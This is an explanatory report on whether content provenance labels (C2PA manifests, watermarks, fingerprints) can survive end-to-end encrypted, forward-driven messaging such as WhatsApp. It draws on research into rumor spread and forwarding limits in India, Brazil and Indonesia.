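# Can Content Provenance Labels Survive End-to-End Encrypted, Forward-Driven Messaging?

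## What is a provenance label, and what must happen for one to reach a private chat?

A provenance label is a notice about where a picture, video or recording came from and how it has changed since, including whether an AI system made or altered it. The file's provenance is the information behind that notice, such as the camera or program that produced the file, the date and any later edits. The main open standard for recording this information comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which technology and media companies formed in 2021. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, according to the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC, 2026), which sets technical standards for news.

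Labels already work to some extent on some public platforms. When someone uploads a video to TikTok, the company's software checks the file for a C2PA record and adds an "AI-generated" notice if the record marks the video as such. TikTok can do this because it can read the upload, whereas a company that carries an encrypted chat cannot read the files sent in it. A file in such a chat may also be forwarded from person to person many times, with no single public post where anyone could attach a notice.

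### One photo, from sender to recipient

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can decrypt a message. Suppose a woman photographs a flooded street and sends the picture to her brother on WhatsApp. WhatsApp's white paper (2016, revised 2024) describes how the app encrypts and sends it.

The picture starts out unencrypted on her phone, where the client (the messaging app) has access to it. The client generates two random keys for this attachment, encrypts the picture with the first, and uses the second to compute a code that will reveal tampering. It uploads the encrypted file to a storage server, so WhatsApp holds the file but has no key to it. The client then sends the brother an ordinary encrypted message containing both keys, a pointer to the stored file, and the file's hash (a short code computed from its bytes that changes if any byte does). WhatsApp's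 servers relay this message but cannot read it either. The brother's phone decrypts the message, fetches the file, confirms that the hash and the tampering code match, and decrypts the picture. If he has linked a laptop to his account, the laptop does the same.

Group chats work much the same way. The sender's client first gives every member's device a shared key, then encrypts each message once, and the server sends a copy of the encrypted message to everyone.

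The brother's phone ends up with exactly the bytes that his sister's client encrypted, so a provenance record that was in the file before encryption is still there after decryption. If a record disappears in an encrypted chat, software that can read the picture removed it on somebody's device, and the makers of that software could have designed it to keep the record. Encryption does prevent a server from inspecting the file as TikTok's does, so any check has to run on a phone or computer at one end.

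WhatsApp does not publish its source code, so for years outsiders had to take much of this on trust. For *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp*, Albrecht, Dowling and Jones reverse-engineered the app and described its group messaging mathematically. Their proofs support the central promise that neither WhatsApp nor Meta can read messages, as King's College London's *WhatsApp still vulnerable to security flaws discovered almost a decade ago* (2025) explains. The researchers also confirmed an old weakness that lets somebody in control of the servers add a stranger to a group. The app notifies members of each arrival, but few people in a group of hundreds will check.

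Readable copies can leave a chat in other ways:

- A user who reports someone sends WhatsApp the last five messages, according to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*. Reporting an encrypted Messenger chat likewise forwards recent messages to Meta, as Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* explains.
- Some businesses have Meta's AI help answer their customers. Meta receives those chats, and WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption* does not count them as end-to-end encrypted.
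- An ordinary chat backup can expose messages to a legal demand, a risk that Activist Checklist's *WhatsApp Security Checklist for Activists* (2026) flags. Users can choose an encrypted backup instead, which WhatsApp describes as unreadable to itself and to the backup provider.

All of these depend on a choice by someone in the conversation, and none gives the company a general view of what is circulating. The company does see a good deal of metadata, including, according to Activist Checklist, group names, group members, and which numbers a person messages and when.

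Companies also decide whether a service encrypts messages at all, and they sometimes reverse that decision. Wicho (2026), in *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado*, reported that Instagram, another Meta service, had announced that it would drop its optional end-to-end encryption from 8 May 2026. On 12 May, Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, welcomed the arrival of end-to-end encryption for texts between iPhones and Android phones over RCS, the successor to SMS.

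### Four ways to mark a file

The most informative kind of marking is a signed record called the C2PA manifest, which the coalition calls a Content Credential when addressing the public. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as its example. The camera writes statements, called assertions, which contain details of the camera, a thumbnail, and one or more hashes of the image. It lists these in a "claim", signs the claim with a cryptographic key, and embeds the package in the JPEG file. Software checking the picture later verifies the signature, looks up the signer's certificate on a list of trusted issuers, and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches. The signer is normally a product, such as a camera or an editing program. A publisher that wants its name on the record adds it with a second certificate.

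That hash, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file. C2PA (2025) requires one in every manifest so that any change to the file invalidates the record. This makes the manifest trustworthy but also brittle, because re-encoding a picture, which means decoding it and compressing it again, can break the match even if the picture looks identical. Many services also discard the information stored beside the image, including the manifest.

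An encoder embeds an invisible watermark by making slight changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice. A decoder can read the pattern afterward, often from an altered copy. The pattern is usually short, perhaps only an identifying number. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file. Software computes a short code from how the picture looks or the recording sounds and compares it with codes in a database. Near-copies get similar codes. C2PA calls a watermark or fingerprint a soft binding when it is used to find the manifest of a file that has lost its own. This works only if somebody stored a copy of the manifest in a repository beforehand.

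The visible label, a logo or line of text on the picture, is the oldest kind. It is the only one of the four that a recipient can read without any software, and it is also the easiest to crop out or fake.

| Marking | What a successful check supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | A known signer vouched for this record, and neither record nor file has changed since | Whether the record was accurate when signed |
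| Invisible watermark | A detector found a known pattern, perhaps with a link to a manifest | Whether this copy matches the original, and whether somebody planted the pattern |
| Fingerprint | The file closely resembles one in a database | Whether the match is correct |
| Visible label | Somebody put the label there | Who did, and on what grounds |

Provenance labels suit pictures, video and sound better than text. Watermarks in text are vulnerable to paraphrase and work worse on short passages (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026, *Media Integrity and Authentication*), and a typical chat message is short.

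The same study, from Microsoft, covers 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. Confidence is high only when the manifest is present and its hash matches, or when a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A picture that an app has re-encoded meets neither condition. Its watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash no longer matches, and the checker cannot tell harmless compression from a deliberate edit. Young and colleagues advise against showing such results to the public. But C2PA designed soft bindings largely for files that platforms have resized or compressed. An app maker who strictly followed the Microsoft advice would show nothing for most re-encoded pictures, even if the watermark survived. The app could instead display a thumbnail of the original and let the viewer compare. IPTC recommends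 storing thumbnails for much the same reason.

### Valid is not true, and missing is not false

C2PA itself says that a valid manifest does not show that a picture is true. A press photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid manifest when someone forwards it with the caption "this morning". A recipient who opens the record might notice the date, but the file passes every check. An accurate manifest can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine photograph, makes a trivial edit with an AI tool, and lets the tool sign the result. The manifest correctly records the use of AI, and an app that reduces this to an "AI" badge will discredit a real event.

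Nor does a missing manifest make a picture false. On this the institutions differ somewhat. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency with Australian, Canadian and British partners, warns that missing provenance should not automatically lower trust, since people may withhold it for privacy or lack the equipment. IPTC hopes that absence will one day be a warning sign in itself. In messaging the NSA's position is the safer one, and a little probability shows why. The absence of a mark should raise suspicion only as far as this ratio exceeds one:

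P(no mark | fake) ÷ P(no mark | genuine)

If an app strips every file it sends, both probabilities equal one, the ratio is one, and the recipient learns nothing from the absence.

### The chain of conditions

For a label to do its work in a private chat, five things have to happen:

- **M**: the camera, program or AI model marks the file when it makes it.
- **S**: the mark survives sending.
- **F**: the mark survives forwarding and moves between apps.
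- **C**: the recipient's device checks for the mark.
- **U**: the recipient sees the result and understands it.

The probability that all five happen is a product, in which each term assumes that the earlier conditions have held:

P(label works) = P(M) × P(S | M) × P(F | M, S) × P(C | M, S, F) × P(U | M, S, F, C)

No term can exceed one, so the product can never be larger than its smallest term, and it is zero if any term is zero. For example, if four of the conditions hold 90% of the time and the recipient's device checks only 5% of the time (these figures are invented), the label works in about 3.3% of cases. If the other four conditions always held, that would rise only to 5%, while raising the checking rate to 50% would bring it to about 33%.

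The terms are conditional because the conditions are not independent. Files with marks come disproportionately from mainstream tools and from people with nothing to hide, so what happens to them is weak evidence about the average rumor. Successive forwards are probably not independent either. If they were, and each preserved a mark 90% of the time, ten forwards would leave about 35% of marks intact. But a watermark that has survived one round of compression is probably more likely than average to survive the next.

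Giving a file both a manifest and a watermark makes it more likely that at least one survives. It doesn't help with the last two conditions, that a device looks for the marks and that a person understands the result.

The first condition is being met more often, though from a low base. IPTC reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft embed Content Credentials in their AI-generated content, that Samsung adds them to AI-edited images on the Galaxy S25, and that Google's Pixel phones and certain Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony cameras support them. Most phones are not on that list. Young and colleagues expect a check on most files to find nothing until the standard is more widely used.

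### Three kinds of sharer

A mark's chance of surviving also depends on who handles the file. An honest forwarder taps "forward" and changes nothing, so the mark only has to survive what the software does to the file. The software's developers could choose to preserve the mark.

The careless sharer means no harm either, but takes a screenshot or crops the picture before passing it on. A screenshot is a new file that shows the same flood but has none of the old metadata, so the manifest and its hard binding are lost however the app handles metadata. Only a soft binding can then link the picture back to its manifest. IPTC says soft bindings can be designed to survive screenshots, cropping and rotation, with some false matches and some misses. If someone takes a screenshot early in a cascade, the tree of shares by which an item spreads, every copy made from it lacks the manifest, including those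 that honest forwarders pass along.

A determined deceiver wants to remove the mark or add a false one. He may use a generator that adds no marks. Otherwise, he can strip the manifest in seconds, and removing a visible label takes little more skill. Young and colleagues cite the many removal tools that appeared online in October 2025 for videos from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Invisible watermarks are harder to remove, but Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as states, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. The deceiver also has to succeed only once, because ordinary people then forward the file for him. Marks on AI output are therefore least effective against determined deceivers, even though they might seem designed to catch them. Signatures on genuine material work better, because a deceiver can delete a news agency's signature from a photograph but cannot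 put it on a forgery without stealing a key or tricking someone into signing.

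## How do rumors travel through messaging apps, and how many of them are made with AI?

Encrypted apps such as WhatsApp cannot read the messages they carry, and researchers see only what people in the chats publish or share with them, so nobody can count all the rumors that circulate. Most of the evidence comes from India and Brazil, much of it from election seasons. It shows roughly how many times a rumor is passed on and how often AI is used in making one.

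### How researchers see into encrypted chats

The easiest way for researchers to collect messages is to join the groups. Many WhatsApp groups, especially political ones, post an invitation link on the web, and anyone who follows it receives all messages sent from then on. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) joined more than 5,000 Indian political groups this way and collected over 5 million messages between October 2018 and June 2019, a period that included a national election.

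Such groups are a poor guide to ordinary chats. *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on studying WhatsApp while protecting users' privacy, points out that most messages on the app go to one person or a small private group. People may censor themselves in front of strangers. The sample also depends on who advertises their groups. About 24% of the groups that Garimella and Eckles found belonged to or loosely supported the BJP, India's ruling party, compared with 5% for Congress, the main opposition. They could not tell how much of this gap came from their search and how much from the parties' actual use of WhatsApp.

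Researchers can study private groups through data donation. *WhatsApp Explorer* (Garimella and Chauchard, 2024) introduced a tool that lets volunteers copy messages from their own groups to researchers, including messages that other members wrote. Projects that use it usually remove phone numbers, blur faces and skip the smallest groups. Volunteers are rarely typical, and they can withhold any group they don't want to share. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2024) collected viral messages in India, Indonesia and Colombia, and all 31 of its Indian donors were Hindu men from a single village with a large Muslim minority.

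Fact-checkers also learn about rumors through tiplines, phone numbers to which people forward messages they want checked. *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2021) compared submissions to one Indian tipline during the 2019 election with the traffic in public groups. Of the images shared 100 or more times in those groups, 67% had also reached the tipline. But only 25% of the tipline's clusters of similar images matched anything in the public groups, and many of the rest presumably came from private chats. People send tiplines the messages they doubt, so a rumor that a whole family believes may never reach one.

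Telegram is easier to study because its channels are largely public. Its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company could check files on its own servers. Tracing a rumor is still laborious because a forwarded message shows only its immediate source. *TeleScope* (2025), a large Telegram dataset, reconstructs longer chains by working backward from channel to channel, but it cannot trace a message through channels outside the dataset.

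### How far and how fast

People who belong to several groups carry messages from one to another. Melo, Vieira and colleagues, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, followed public political groups around the 2018 and 2019 elections in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and linked any two groups that shared a member. Of the 5,839 Indian groups, 93% formed a single connected network, and the average distance between two groups was about three links. WhatsApp capped groups at 256 members at the time, but some Indian users belonged to more than 300 groups. The connected share was lower in Brazil (65%) and Indonesia (55%), perhaps because the researchers followed far fewer groups there.

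Among images that appeared at least twice, 80% lasted no more than two days, although a few in Brazil and India were still appearing two months later. False images seem to spread faster. Fabrício Benevenuto, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais who worked on the forwarding study, also helped track 85 false images across several hundred Brazilian groups during the 2018 campaign. The images, which fact-checkers had found false, made up about 1% of all image posts but reached 44% of the groups. Of the reposts of false images, 60% came within 100 minutes of the previous post, compared with 40% for other images. False images and other images circulated for similar lengths of time.

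A warning that takes a few days to prepare will therefore miss most of a rumor's audience, but a mark inside the file is there from the first copy onward, as long as it survives.

Caetano, Almeida and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attention Cascades in WhatsApp Groups*, studied threads of replies inside single groups, so their "cascades" don't track messages forwarded from one group to another. They collected 1.75 million messages from 120 Brazilian groups over a year and found 666 threads containing text that fact-checkers had debunked. Threads with falsehoods ran deeper and involved more people in political groups than in non-political ones, but only 49 of the 666 came from non-political groups, so the comparison is shaky. Threads with falsehoods also tended to be shorter-lived. The researchers guess that people lose interest once somebody spots the fake.

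Members of the donated private groups rarely seem to spot false messages, or at least to say so. Garimella and colleagues identified 275 false viral messages across their three countries and found almost no case of a member correcting one. A label on the picture might often be the only thing that prompts a reader to doubt it.

The best evidence on how content moves between groups comes from *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025). About 3,500 people in the northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh donated 5.2 million messages from 5,953 groups, covering October 2023 to June 2024. The median group had 104 members. A professional fact-checker reviewed about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" and classed about a fifth as misinformation.

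Liu and colleagues could see when an item reached each of these groups but not where it had come from. They inferred the likely path from timing, treating one group as a more probable source for another if the two posts were close together. They then fitted an idealized tree to the fragments they had, in which each group passes the item to *b* others and this repeats for *h* rounds. Adding up the layers gives the number of groups that the item reaches:

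groups reached = 1 + b + b² + … + b^h = (b^(h+1) − 1) ÷ (b − 1)

| Messages | b | h | Groups reached, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | 770 |
| Other viral messages | 3.47 | 4.77 | 530 |
| Unlabeled messages | 2.85 | 4.50 | 170 |

The last column applies the formula to the average *b* and *h*, so it is only a rough guide to scale, but it shows how a small difference in *b* compounds. Using real group sizes, Liu and colleagues estimate that harmful messages (misinformation, hate speech and propaganda together) reach about five times as many people as normal messages and nearly twice as many as other viral messages. The second comparison is fairer because the fact-checker selected all the harmful messages from the viral ones.

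The absolute numbers are less reliable than the ranking. They depend on an assumption that the donors' groups were about 2% of the total, and raising that share from 1% to 5% lowers the estimate of *b* for misinformation from 4.24 to 3.13. The method also overestimated depth by around 20% when Liu and colleagues tried it on simulated cascades about six layers deep, so real rumors may take fewer steps than the table shows.

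The tree's shape still matters for provenance. With *b* at 3.68, nearly three quarters of the groups are in the final layer, so most people who see a viral rumor get a copy that has been forwarded through the whole chain.

Most forwarded messages never get that far. The same data include about 1.2 million forwarded messages, of which 69% had a hop count of one and only 6% had a hop count of five or more. A mark that survived just two forwards would still be on most of the forwarded messages in people's chats, but it would be missing from the small minority that reach the most people. Hop counts also understate how far a file has traveled, because someone who saves a picture and sends it as a new message resets the count to zero.

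Telegram data also link crossing between communities to wider reach. *Bridging Nodes and Narrative Flows* (2024) covers 1,748 public channels and groups with over 900,000 messages. False claims that crossed from one cluster of channels to another got 3.1 times as many views as those that stayed in one. Popularity must explain some of that gap, since a popular claim has more chances to cross.

### Traffic between chats and the open web

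Rumors also move between chats and public sites. Benevenuto and the other researchers compared when each of the Brazilian images first appeared in a monitored WhatsApp group with when Google first indexed it on the web. They found that 95% of the ordinary images had appeared on the web first, compared with only 45% of the false ones. Another 35% of the false images appeared in the WhatsApp groups first, and 20% appeared in both places on the same day.

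Those figures probably exaggerate WhatsApp's role as a source, because Google can take a while to index a page. That delay is less likely to explain the difference between false and ordinary images, since it affects both. False images that came from the web had been there for 425 days on average before they reached a group, while those that started in the groups took less than six days to reach the web.

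Both directions cause problems for labels. A picture that comes from the web has been through at least one other service, which may have re-encoded it and removed its manifest, so even a messaging app that preserved every manifest it received would get many files without one. If the public site showed an AI notice beside the post, saving the picture doesn't save the notice. A rumor that begins in a chat may spread for days before there is any public post for a platform to label.

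### What the rumors consist of

Garimella and Eckles had three journalists examine 2,500 images from their Indian groups: 500 chosen at random and the 2,000 most shared. They estimate that about 13% of image shares were misinformation. This is closer to a lower bound than a central estimate, because the journalists could not determine whether about 40% of the images were misinformation. False images were about twice as common among the most shared images as in the random sample.

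In 2019, before image generators were in common use, roughly 34% of the false images were old pictures taken out of context. Another 30% were memes with invented quotes or statistics, and about 10% were photographs doctored with ordinary editing software. The rest included health scares, fake alerts and superstitions. Without image generators, people mostly reused existing material or typed words onto a picture.

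The tipline received similar material. Photographs of newspapers and other images dominated by text made up over 40% of its pictures, and memes about 35%. Its three most popular images, all false, were an old government circular about a terrorist plot, a picture supposedly showing Pakistani flags at a political rally, and doctored screenshots of a TV news program. People also submitted versions of one text-only message 2,121 times, in five languages. It gave voters incorrect instructions on what to do if their names were missing from the electoral roll.

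Video has grown more important. In the messages that Garimella and colleagues collected in 2023 and 2024, nearly half of the misinformation was video. Misinformation made up 26% of viral messages in the Indian sample, 30.5% in the Indonesian sample and 10.5% in the Colombian sample. Much of the political video in Colombia was real clips of politicians or news broadcasts with inflammatory text added on top. Indonesian students forwarded medical advice, such as the claim that raw papaya juice cures dengue fever.

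Voice notes are the least studied type. *A First Look at COVID-19 Messages on WhatsApp in Pakistan*, a 2020 paper, cites an analysis of 20,000 audio messages from 330 public groups that found false recordings spread further than the rest. A voice note may be a genuine recording of someone who is wrong or lying.

### How much of it is AI

Garimella and Chauchard made an early count of AI-made content in messages donated from three villages in central and northern India. Of more than 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023, they found fewer than a dozen made with AI, or under 1%. Several were harmless or just crude, such as inspirational clips and an erotic video. The deceptive ones included pictures of a futuristic railway station supposedly in Ayodhya. The researchers found no AI-written text, but they might not have recognized it.

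India's general election in the spring of 2024 brought fewer deepfakes than many people had feared. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which runs a tipline and works with a dozen Indian media organizations, wrote in an article for the World Economic Forum (2024) that it had seen few deepfakes, more real videos with synthetic audio, and many "cheapfakes", meaning fakes made with ordinary editing. Context, a news site, also reported that simple edits and misleading old footage were more common than deepfakes. The unit does not seem to have published a comparable tally for 2025 or 2026.

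Some fact-checkers count how many of their checks involve AI, and at the Indian outlet BOOM the share has risen sharply. Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, found that AI featured in 219 of the 1,067 fact-checks BOOM published in 2025, or 20.5%, up from 8.35% in 2024. Alt News, another Indian outlet, checked 39 AI-made videos or images in 2025, about 8% of its 486 fact-checks. In Britain, Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* describes a "step change in volume" of AI misinformation.

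Two outlets covering the same country in the same year differ by a factor of two and a half, which suggests that these figures depend heavily on what editors choose to check. They also aren't directly comparable with the village count, because Garimella and Chauchard divided by all viral messages, including greetings and jokes, while the outlets divided by claims suspicious enough to investigate. If about a fifth of viral messages in the villages were false, as in Uttar Pradesh soon afterward, then a dozen AI items would have been at most 3% of the false ones, which is the figure to compare with the outlets' 8% and 20%.

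Fact-checkers draw heavily on public platforms, where AI images may be more common than in chats. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) estimates that about 12% of images in election posts on X were made with AI, and that a tenth of the people who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them. Many of these images were presumably satire or decoration, so the 12% figure doesn't measure how much deception there was.

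Nobody appears to have repeated the village count on private WhatsApp messages from 2025 or 2026. A reasonable guess is that AI was used in making between a few percent and a fifth of false items in Indian chats in 2025. The figure is probably higher now, because generators have improved and more people use them, but it would have to rise a lot for AI-made rumors to outnumber the rest.

### Which of these a label could catch

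A label saying that AI made a file can only help with rumors made with AI. A capture record is a manifest that a camera signs when it takes a picture, so it covers pictures taken with a camera instead. The table assumes that the mark survives and that the recipient sees it.

| Type of rumor | AI label | Capture record |
|---|---|---|
| Old photo or video with a false caption | No help | Helps if the date or place contradicts the caption |
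| Picture doctored with ordinary software | No help | Helps if the viewer can compare it with the original |
| Meme with an invented quote or statistic | No help, even if AI drew the background | No help |
| Photograph of a newspaper or document | Helps only if AI made the document and the mark survived being photographed | Little help, since the camera did photograph that page |
| Typed message | Almost no help | No help |
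| Voice note from a real person telling a false story | No help | No help |
| AI-made picture or video, or cloned voice | Helps if the generator marked it | No record exists, but most genuine files lack one too |

The false images of 2019 give a rough upper limit on how much provenance labels could have helped. AI labels would have identified almost none of them. Capture records might have helped with the old and doctored pictures, about 44% of the total, if every camera had signed its photographs and every app had kept the signatures. Provenance records could have done little about the memes.

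### A true photograph with a false caption

In 2019, Brazil's education minister justified cutting university budgets by claiming that campuses were full of naked people. Within 24 hours, circulation of old, out-of-context pictures of nude students rose by 950% in the WhatsApp groups that Benevenuto's team monitored, according to Poynter (2019), a journalism institute. An AI label would not have helped, because the pictures were real. A checker that reported only whether a file was authentic would have made matters worse by marking them as authentic.

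A capture date is more useful, but only against certain lies. Garimella and Eckles found old photographs that people passed off as the results of an Indian attack on Pakistan in 2019. A label reading "Taken in 2014" would refute such a caption. In the Brazilian case, an old date would have weakened the story without refuting it, since the minister was making a general claim about student life. In Colombia, Garimella and colleagues repeatedly found a warning about escaped convicts who abduct children, which has circulated in Latin America since 2016, often with photographs of the supposed criminals. A date can't show whether the man in the picture abducted anyone. It would help even less with the tipline's old circular, because anyone can photograph an old document today and get an accurate record with today's date.

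The picture must also have a provenance record in the first place. People who want to mislead usually reuse a picture that is already online, and nearly all the photographs now online come from cameras that did not sign them. That will change only as signed photographs accumulate. Even then, many photographers will have good reasons to leave out the location, which would expose a flood in one country passed off as a flood in another.

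Old pictures could be identified without a signature. Garimella and Eckles suggest a shared database of old and fact-checked images, which software could search for the fingerprint of each incoming image. It would find many matches, because people were still forwarding false messages that had been debunked. Of the 275 false messages that Garimella and colleagues found in private groups, fact-checkers had already debunked 97.

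## What do forwarding limits do to the spread of a rumor?

A forwarding limit caps how many chats a person can forward a message to at once. WhatsApp has tightened its limits several times since 2018, mainly to slow rumors. Because the company cannot read messages, it has to apply the same limits regardless of what a message says.

### From 256 chats to one

Forwarding was once close to unrestricted. Melo and colleagues give the original limit as 256 chats, while according to Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, a company statement from 2018, people could forward to everyone in their address book. That year, rumors about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed more than two dozen people. The limits then came in stages:

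- **July 2018.** WhatsApp added a "Forwarded" tag, which BOOM's *5 Things To Know About WhatsApp's 'Forwarded Label' Feature* (2018) described at its launch. About a week later it began testing a limit of 20 chats worldwide and five in India, where it also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures and videos, as Fortune (2018) reported.
- **January 2019.** After six months of testing, WhatsApp (2018) updated its announcement to make five chats the limit everywhere.
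- **April 2020.** Early in the pandemic, WhatsApp restricted messages with a hop count of five or more to one chat at a time.
- **May 2022.** WhatsApp restricted any message that somebody had already forwarded to one group at a time, according to a statement that the company gave Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, in 2024.

The rules in that statement allow a user to forward a new message to up to five chats of any kind. Once it has been forwarded, the next person can still choose up to five chats, but only one can be a group. Once the hop count reaches five, the next person can choose only one chat. These limits apply to each forwarding action, so a user can forward the same message repeatedly. MacRumors (2020) noted that mass forwarding remained possible but took more repetitive effort.

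Other changes have made it easier to reach many people. WhatsApp has raised its maximum group size from 256 to 1,024 and introduced communities, which speed up sharing across several groups. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil* argues that such features make some of the earlier restrictions look cosmetic.

Facebook Messenger had a five-chat limit on forwarding by April 2020, according to PhoneArena's *WhatsApp limits message forwarding to "one chat at a time"*. Telegram limited each forward to one chat, according to Melo's doctoral thesis, *Activism and Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2022). But a Telegram group could have 200,000 members, so one forward could reach far more people than five on WhatsApp.

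### Counting hops inside an encrypted message

WhatsApp's clients, not its servers, count how many times a message has been forwarded. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks WhatsApp's features, explains that each message contains a hidden counter that starts at zero. When a recipient taps "forward", her client adds one to the counter and encrypts it with the new copy. The next client decrypts the message, reads the number, and uses it to choose the tag and set the forwarding limit. Recipients see "Forwarded" from the first forward and "Forwarded many times", with a double arrow, from the fifth.

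The counter does not identify the author or any earlier forwarder. In 2018 WhatsApp told BOOM that it did not log how many times people had forwarded a message and that it withheld the creator's identity to protect people who share private information.

The forward count measures the length of one path, not the number of copies. If one reader in each chat forwards a message to five new chats, 780 chats (5 + 25 + 125 + 625) will have received it before anyone sees the "many times" tag. Melo gives an example in which a file is shared 19 times and only one copy gets that tag.

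The forward count is also easy to reset. Someone can copy the text into a new message, save a picture and send it from the phone's gallery, or send a screenshot. Popular Science's *How to get rid of the ‘forwarded’ label on WhatsApp* recommends tapping "Share" instead of "Forward" for pictures and videos, so that a borrowed joke looks original. In each case, the client sends a new message with a count of zero. WhatsApp's servers can't connect it to the old one, because the client re-encrypts the file and stores it at a new address.

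### A rumor as an epidemic

Melo and colleagues tested the limits by simulation in 2019. They used data from the public political groups described earlier, from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. The data covered 17,465 users in Brazil, 362,739 in India and 8,388 in Indonesia. They modeled a rumor as an infection that passes between people who share a group.

At any moment each user is in one of three states. Susceptible users (S) have not seen the rumor, exposed users (E) have seen it but not shared it, and infected users (I) share it. Melo's thesis gives the equations:

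dS/dt = −βIS

dE/dt = βIS − αE

dI/dt = αE

β sets how fast sharers expose other people, and α sets how readily exposed people start sharing. The simulation adds a third parameter, φ, which is the maximum number of groups a sharer can send the rumor to. The simulation runs in rounds, starting with one randomly chosen sharer in the largest connected part of the network.

With α and β both at 0.1, the researchers compared limits of 5, 20 and 256 groups. The rumor spread through the whole network within about 60 rounds under all three, and the lower limits slowed it only slightly. They then varied α from 0.001 to 1 and measured how long the rumor took to infect everyone. Limits made the largest difference in India. The paper reports a delay of about tenfold in its results, but its conclusion gives a delay of up to a hundredfold relative to the 256-group limit.

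To convert rounds into minutes, the simulation had each sharer wait before sending, with some of the waiting times taken from how real images had spread. Even with the five-group limit, the rumor reached 60% of Indian users within 200 minutes in one version. It reached about half of users in Brazil in two days, and took more than two weeks to reach 80% in Indonesia. The Indian groups contained a lot of automated, spam-like posting, which may explain part of the difference.

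Melo and colleagues concluded that limits delay a highly viral rumor but don't stop it. The failure to stop it follows largely from how they built the model. In the basic version, nobody loses interest, so everyone in a connected network eventually shares the rumor, and a limit can only change when they do. In another version, the rumor expires. A rumor that lasted 100 rounds exposed more than half of users, and one that lasted 150 infected nearly all. But the researchers ran this version only with a limit of five, so it cannot show whether a lower limit would have contained the rumor.

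Melo's thesis later added a forwarding limit of one to the basic model, which slowed the rumor substantially in every network. Cutting the limit from 20 to five had hardly affected the Brazilian and Indonesian users because few of them belonged to more than five groups. Many belonged to at least two, so a limit of one affected far more of them.

### When a limit can stop a rumor

A simpler calculation shows when a limit could do more than delay. Suppose that a person who forwards a rumor sends it to *k* chats, that each chat has *m* readers, and that each reader forwards it with probability *p*. The average number of new chats that each chat leads to is:

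R = k × m × p

The rumor grows if R is above one and dies out if R is below one. In groups of 100 readers where one in a hundred forwards the rumor (*m* = 100, *p* = 0.01), R is 5 if each forwarder sends it to five chats (*k* = 5), and the fifth round alone reaches 3,125 new chats. If each forwarder sends it to one chat (*k* = 1), R is 1, and each round reaches about as many new chats as the one before.

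WhatsApp's 2020 rule, however, takes effect only once the hop count reaches five. Until then, the rumor in this example multiplies by five each round, and it then levels off at 3,125 new chats per round. The 2022 rule takes effect after the first forward. The rumor reaches five groups in the first round but only about five more in each later round, because only one of the five chats a person forwards it to can then be a group. The other four must be individuals, who add few readers. On paper, the 2022 rule is therefore much stricter.

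Group size matters as much as the limit. With *k* = 1 and groups of 100, a rumor grows only if more than one reader in 100 forwards it. In groups of 1,024, about one in 1,000 is enough. At *p* = 0.01, a limit of one with groups of 1,024 gives an R of about 10, compared with 5 for a limit of five with groups of 100.

The formula doesn't account for people who belong to several of the same groups and see the rumor more than once, which lowers the real R. It also ignores people who forward the rumor repeatedly, which raises R, and the many who forward it to fewer chats than the limit allows, which lowers R.

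The hop counts that Liu and colleagues collected in Uttar Pradesh give a rough idea of R in real chats under the present limits:

| Hop count | Messages | Ratio to previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 803,607 | |
| 2 | 179,204 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 70,262 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 34,192 | 0.49 |

If the sampled groups receive a steady share of the copies at each hop, each ratio approximates R. All three are well below one, so the average forwarded message was dying out. The ratio rises with each hop, presumably because the less contagious messages drop out early.

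Liu and colleagues also estimate that content with a hop count of five or more passed from each group to 3.38 others on average, even though people could forward it to only one chat at a time. This can happen because several members of a group can each forward the same message, and some will do so repeatedly. The estimate is not directly comparable with the ratios, because it excludes content that appeared in only one sampled group and includes re-uploaded copies. Still, it suggests that the one-chat limit does not bring R below one for the most viral material.

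The limits may have changed how messages spread. *Virality of Information Diffusion on WhatsApp* (2024), a conference abstract, examined more than 760,000 messages from 1,600 Indian groups. Large cascades of text and video grew mainly through long chains of forwards, whereas on public platforms they more often grow through people sending an item to many groups at once. The researchers attribute this difference to WhatsApp's limits, which is plausible, but they had no data from before the limits to test it.

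### WhatsApp's own figures

WhatsApp reported that the five-chat limit cut total forwards by over 25%, and that the 2020 limit cut the number of highly forwarded messages by over 70%. It has not given Mozilla or anyone else a comparable figure for the 2022 rule.

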